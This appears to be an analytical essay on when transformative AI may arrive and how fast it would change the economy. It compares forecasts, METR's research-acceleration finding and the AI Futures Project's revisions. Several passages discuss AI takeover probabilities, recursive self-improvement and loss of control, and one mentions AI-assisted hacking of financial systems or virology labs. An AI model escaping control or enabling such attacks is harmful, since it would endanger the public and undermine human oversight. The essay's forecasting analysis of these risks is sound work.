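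In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe how technology and society affect each other, not how large the effects are. They expect institutions to shape AI's future and reject the idea that AI will determine its own. They are turning the essay into a book, due in 2027, and answer common misunderstandings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that they do not mean to play down AI's effects but disagrees with the framing.

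Electricity is their main analogy, according to a summary of their work. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and did not reach about half until around 1920. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The greater gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the work, which often meant putting up a new building.

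Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, decades after large firms bought their first computers. Electricity took about 40 years to go from its first commercial use to supplying half of factory power. If AI took only a quarter as long to spread that far, it would still need about ten years.

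But AI might be able to redesign a factory, which electric motors could not do. It can already write the code that connects two databases, and a more capable system could train staff, translate old records and plan a new way of working. Binder argues that AI able to do human work would spread more like skilled workers entering the economy than like the car or the train. An employer can put a new employee to work without rebuilding the company. He adds that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet.

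This reply is strongest for office work that someone can do remotely. AI could use the same software and instructions as the person it replaced, so the firm would not have to reorganise first. The reply is weaker where work has to wait for permission. An AI system can prepare an application to a regulator in minutes, but the regulator may still take a year to decide. Managers also have to decide what an AI may do unsupervised, and they will want evidence that it is reliable. The speed at which individuals try a chatbot is poor evidence of how soon firms will hand whole jobs to AI, because using a tool for some tasks is much easier than giving it responsibility for all of them.

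Binder also argues that a few years of diffusion matter little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years can change the answer for a forecast that ends in December 2030.

Suppose AI that can do all cognitive work at almost no cost arrives at the end of 2028, and firms hand over that work at a steady pace.

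| Time firms need to hand over all cognitive work | Total gain in output by the end of 2030, σ = 0.3 | Total gain in output by the end of 2030, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | 87% |
| 5 years | 6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3% | 11% |

Growth is explosive only if adoption takes two years and substitution is easy. If adoption takes ten years, which would still be much faster than it was for electricity, the gain is at most about 5% a year on top of ordinary growth.

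### What economists expect, and what the statistics could show

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Even the higher figure would raise world growth only from about 3% to 3.7%. Binder objects that Acemoglu's analysis in effect assumes AI stays at its 2023 level for ten years. The objection is fair because AI has improved a great deal since then, but better models do not remove the delays in using them.

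*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. The two groups also disagree about the timing of automation. Two people could use the same economic model, with the same σ, and still make very different forecasts if one expects AI to do all cognitive work by 2028 and the other expects it to do a little more each decade.

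AI's current effect on the economy would be hard to detect in growth statistics. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was less than 0.05% of world output, even after growing several-fold within a year. Users may gain much more than they pay, but even a gain of ten times that revenue would be smaller than the usual revisions to a year's growth figures. Steady growth so far is therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration, though it does rule out the claim that AI has already transformed the whole economy.

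Software is a good place to look for early effects, because AI is most capable there. But software accounts for only about 2% of American national income. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making all of it free would raise output by about 1% to 3%, spread over the years the change took. AI could therefore completely transform programming with little visible effect on total output.

### Changes that need few users

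The same arithmetic that limits the benefits of AI can increase the harm. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, if a task makes up 10% of the economy, making it unlimited raises output by 11%. Cutting it to a tenth of its usual amount lowers output by 47%, because everything else depends on it. In the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A single group with access to such a system could do this before most firms had decided whether to buy it.

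Governments can also react before firms do. Binder notes that the American government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 days after its release, because models had become so good at hacking. Evidence of what the model could do was enough for the government to act, even without widespread economic use.

AI could change military power through software or through factories. A few specialists can use AI to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Building weapons takes longer, though drones are faster to build than most. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and they think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges. During the war in Ukraine, small workshops started production without purpose-built factories. Binder describes a larger military advantage, in which a country two years ahead produces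 four times as much as its rival, but this requires an economy that already doubles every year.

His political argument also needs widespread automation. Governments have depended on citizens for taxes and military service, which has given citizens some power over them. If machines generated the revenue and did the fighting, a government could ignore its people, as some oil-rich states do. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* asks whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in building such an economy, even if they were not the first to develop the AI. These changes are unlikely to be complete by 2031, but a ruler could replace some of the officials or soldiers who might refuse an order without automating the whole economy.

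AI can produce scientific results with even fewer users. Binder notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, without any change in how most firms work. Results that need physical testing take longer. A new drug, for example, still needs trials on patients and a factory to make it.

Loss of control needs no growth in output at all, so economic statistics might give no warning of it.

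## What forecasters predicted, how they did and what they expect now

Most early forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. For a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters thought it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions were similar to those of amateurs and to those that had already failed.

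Simon's failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence against forecasts that extend a measured trend, because he had no way to measure how far machines still had to go. The best-known early forecast of that kind was Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she started from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train, and estimated how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency would grow. She then took a weighted average of five guesses at how much computation AGI would need, some of them based on the human brain, and calculated that AI companies would have that much in the 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own date to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's help with AI research to the calculation, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

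According to Astral Codex Ten, most of Cotra's premises are right but her date is about twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived, so that verdict is itself a forecast. Still, someone could identify the right causes and miss by decades, because the date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. If AGI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute, it would arrive in 2032 with tenfold annual growth, in 2040 with fourfold growth, and in 2050 with 2.5-fold growth.

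### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026 Todd compared recent forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025. LEAP's forecasts can be broken down by group, including AI experts and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
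|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
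| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effects by now (most forecasters) | No large effects |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow a logistic curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, even though it looks no bigger than going from 10% to 12%.

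AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Less than two years later, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof has passed computer checks, but mathematicians have not yet generally accepted it. It also might not count under a strict reading of the survey question, because the mathematician steered Claude's work. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had expected such a result, a forecast Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

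Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Todd suggests that anyone who heard them predict something within six months should have expected it in 6 to 18. If longer predictions slip in the same proportion, something predicted within two years could take six, so the rule is little help in judging what will happen by 2030. One long-range prediction, Anthropic's stated expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, can be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates it precisely enough to test, gives the company some credit for making a prediction, and considers it unlikely to come true. Other statements are too vague to grade. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, but he gave no date.

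Todd's comparison covers a single stretch of unusually fast progress, so his questions are not independent tests. Anyone who expected the slower trend to return would have guessed too low on nearly all of them. A comparison made in August 2025 would have looked different. ryan_greenblatt wrote then that he had seen fairly good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by that month, but GPT-5, the newest model, had just been measured at a little over two hours. He found that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps those arguments implied.

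A year later, Greenblatt was too cautious. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Forecasts of AI performance on easily checked programming tasks were also too low. Redwood Research had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but by spring 2026 it put the ratio at about 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible.

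### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes enough numbers for its authors to grade its accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. They concluded that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July their preliminary figure was 75%.

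The percentage depends on how they average the predictions. They prefer the figure from grouping predictions into categories, which was 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and December 2028. Even the slower pace would bring superintelligence before 2031. But these dates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace throughout, even once AI is improving itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the dates, before accounting for AI's help with research.

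The overall grade also hid a large failure. By the authors' own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that time, as a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts points out. The 65% grade came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Revenue was at 80% and later overtook the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while *AI 2027* had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

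The measure with the worst grade later changed the most. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That contribution may have gone from far behind schedule to well ahead of it within nine months. But the early grade may have been too low, because researchers had little good evidence about uplift at the time, and METR's new estimate may be too high. The two measurements were also made with different methods, so the size of the jump is much less certain than the headlines suggest.

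### From benchmarks to social forecasts

In Todd's comparison, forecasters made their largest errors on benchmarks and smaller ones on how much people would use AI. Most correctly predicted that the economy would not change much by 2026, and Todd agreed, despite expecting faster technical progress than most of the panel. Errors about benchmarks therefore did not necessarily lead to errors about society, and the forecasters who got benchmarks right have not yet shown that they can predict anything else.

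The correct forecast about the economy deserves only modest credit. Large economies rarely change much in 18 months, so a forecast of no sharp change is nearly always right, even in the years before one happens. The result also doesn't count against the forecasters who expect a transformation, because they expect it after AI has automated research.

Predictions of AI's social effects can also fail when the technology arrives on time. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, one participant quotes an *AI 2027* author as acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. Someone replied that *AI 2027* did not depict such propaganda by mid-2026, and that the fear belongs to an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Even with that correction, the example shows why social effects are hard to predict. A forecaster can extend a trend to predict how well a model will write, but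 predicting how its writing will affect an election requires knowing how voters, journalists and rival campaigns will respond.

Good technical forecasts are therefore evidence about the first three premises of the argument and, to some extent, the fourth, but they are weak evidence about how fast institutions will change.

### How the AI Futures Project's date moved

The AI Futures Project has published more dated forecasts than almost anyone else, and has moved its dates both earlier and later. In this table, an Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also replace the researchers.

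| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automation of coding | 2027 (most likely single year) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 or around 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |

The most likely single year can be much earlier than the median. Someone who considers 2027 the most likely year, with a 25% chance, could still have a median of 2029 or 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the December change as a delay to a "doom timeline", but Kokotajlo had said their estimates were already later than 2027 when the group published the scenario. The new model put superintelligence in 2034.

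*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than those of the group's previous model. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's finding at Anthropic, if correct, directly contradicts that assumption.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's new task suite, results for three new models, and a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizons as reasons for the April revision. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also relaxed the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, so part of the change came from judgement rather than data.

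By August the group was dissatisfied with time horizons, because the forecast dates depended so heavily on the horizon required and the shape of the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added forecasts based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The group's dates became slightly earlier, and they wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's result was unexpected under their model.

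Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder became slightly later in December 2025, then moved more than a year earlier by April. His date for a SAR moved roughly another year earlier between August and November. The group had announced that it would revise its forecasts every quarter, and it is good practice to do so when evidence arrives, but the next change could be as large, in either direction.

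### The November update, method by method

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new dates for a SAR. They first estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. METR attributes about 80% of a doubling to AI. This is a 1.8-fold acceleration if the 80% refers to the extra speed, or 1.7-fold if it is measured on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

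| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
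| Davidson's toy model | Feedback strong enough for a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first method assumes that AI's taste will keep improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation. Its two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's settings.

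Labour uplift gives the latest date. In August the group had used a similar method for coding, extrapolating uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own uplift rose from about 4 in spring to about 12 in October, so this figure rose from 3 to 11, doubling roughly every three months. If staff overstated it fourfold both times, the growth rate would be the same, but reaching any given level would take two more doublings, or about six months. If they exaggerated more as the models became more impressive, the delay would be longer. Lifland and colleagues accept that self-reports may be too optimistic, but also think that assuming exponential growth may be too conservative.

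The method based on automation levels relies on Anthropic's own grading of its research. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August. If that growth followed an S-curve, the share would pass 90% early in 2027. But a person still supervises the work Claude leads, so a forecast of fully automated research has to extend the trend to a level of automation that nobody has observed yet.

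Labour uplift has lately grown by a larger factor with each ECI point, and the fourth method assumes that this factor will keep rising in a straight line. With staff's reports of their uplift, this gives a date of December 2027 for the arrival of a SAR. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the date moves up to July, because the same total gain would have happened in less time, all of it within the past year.

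The last method starts from the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings. In August, fewer than 4% of the simulations based on Kokotajlo's settings had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The authors kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a SAR is February 2027, partly because AI has the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's November tests, in which its researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

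The authors also tried keeping only the simulations that had a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 as well. This gives later dates, because most of the other simulations had reached 1.7 by an even steeper path. Even on this slower path, the extra speed from AI rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months.

Filtering treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, and 10% of the time if it had not. Someone who trusted the August model would have given that speedup a 4% probability, and should raise it to only 20% after METR's report. The authors could answer that the surprise is stronger evidence against their model than against METR's estimate. But then there is also little reason to trust a date taken from the model's most extreme simulations.

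Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong, considering different settings and changes to its structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

Overall, they forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The six methods seem to support one another, but most depend on about a year of data from Anthropic. OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, so applying the same methods to its data would have meant extrapolating a much weaker acceleration.

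### Shorter timelines and a stronger explosion

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the METR result as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

He divides the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first stage now looks much stronger to him. His view of the second has changed little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a problem. He thinks the third may be somewhat stronger, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came unusually easily. Someone who doubts that AI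 caused the acceleration should revise their view of the third stage most, because the extra progress must then have another cause.

Davidson adds that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strictest claims about limited compute, which he has seen economists endorse. The result is less decisive than he suggests. If extra labour could at most double research effort, and better software accounts for half of AI progress, AI could speed up overall progress at most 1.5-fold. METR's central estimate is above that limit, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, which is below it.

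### Current forecasts side by side

Paul Christiano has made the most alarming individual forecast. In an interview on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he compared the chance of takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, an estimate not limited to one year. BetaKit reports his view that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, billions of AI systems could outperform the best humans at everything in late 2030.

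Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Months later, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He warns equally against plans that fail if AI arrives in 2027 and plans that fail if it takes longer.

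Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discuss a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself enormously without more computing power or real-world data.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | During 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
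| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% | |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | About 33% | Developers do not slow down |
| Christiano | AI takeover | By November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% | |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected | |
| Kokotajlo | Software-only singularity | By late 2029 | Over 50% | |
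| Erdil | Software-only singularity | By late 2029 | 10–20% | |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | |
| AI academics, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 50% | |
| AI researchers, December 2024 survey | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | 50% | |

The two surveys predate most of the progress in the other rows, so the dates they forecast are better evidence of what researchers believed then than of what they believe now. The date in the last row already looks far too late.

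Few of the newer forecasts cover the end of 2030 directly. If Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence applied afresh every year, the chance of it arriving by then would be about 81%. That probably overstates his view, because a year without superintelligence would be evidence that AI's self-improvement is weaker than he fears, so the chance in later years should fall. If Erdil's 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity over three years continued at the same rate, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 13% to 26%.

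The forecasters who give early dates also know one another's work and often use the same evidence. Mother Jones notes that the AI safety community is small and that Christiano and Cotra are married. It reports that most people in the community still expect extreme risks within a few years rather than a few months. Several forecasts in the table moved after the same METR report, so if METR overestimated the acceleration, those forecasts would all be too early.

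### Which premise each side doubts

Some sceptics doubt that the measurements describe real ability. Gary Marcus, who dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", objects to time horizons based on 50% success. Ramez Naam thinks that test results greatly exaggerate what agents do at work. Estimates of that gap differ. In spring Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap did not seem to be growing quickly. Naam's later comparison, which used an 80% success rate, found a gap more than ten times as large.

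Others have dropped this objection. The essay *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who drew early dates from METR's chart, but in a note added in 2026, its author admitted to apparently having been wrong.

Someone who uses AI at work wrote to Patel with the related complaint that he saw nothing like the gains Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel largely accepts the observation. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job, and he thinks it is wrong to believe that current models could automate all white-collar work. His forecast requires AI to become good at AI research first. If he is right about that order, disappointing results in offices would be poor evidence of what was happening at the AI companies.

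Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far AI can speed up its own development. Erdil accepts that AI has become very capable, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to expect software to keep improving through many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate its own research in 2027, though perhaps not until 2028 or 2029. He expects many of AI's present weaknesses, including its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates, so he considers them a poor argument against an early date.

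Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities are closer than they seem. Evidence about seven times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if Erdil is right would be enough to raise Erdil's probability from about 15% to 55%. Similar accelerations at several companies, lasting through 2027, might be strong enough evidence. Erdil has also made easily checked predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

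Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly doubt the last premise, about AI's effect on the world. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly even as the technology improves. Todd's forecast that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while fits their view of the present, though he expects much faster progress in AI itself. An early SAR would not refute their view, because they could accept that a laboratory had automated its research and still expect hospitals, courts and factories to take years to change. Growth of 30% a year before 2031 would refute it, as would AI systems taking control without those institutions first adopting them.
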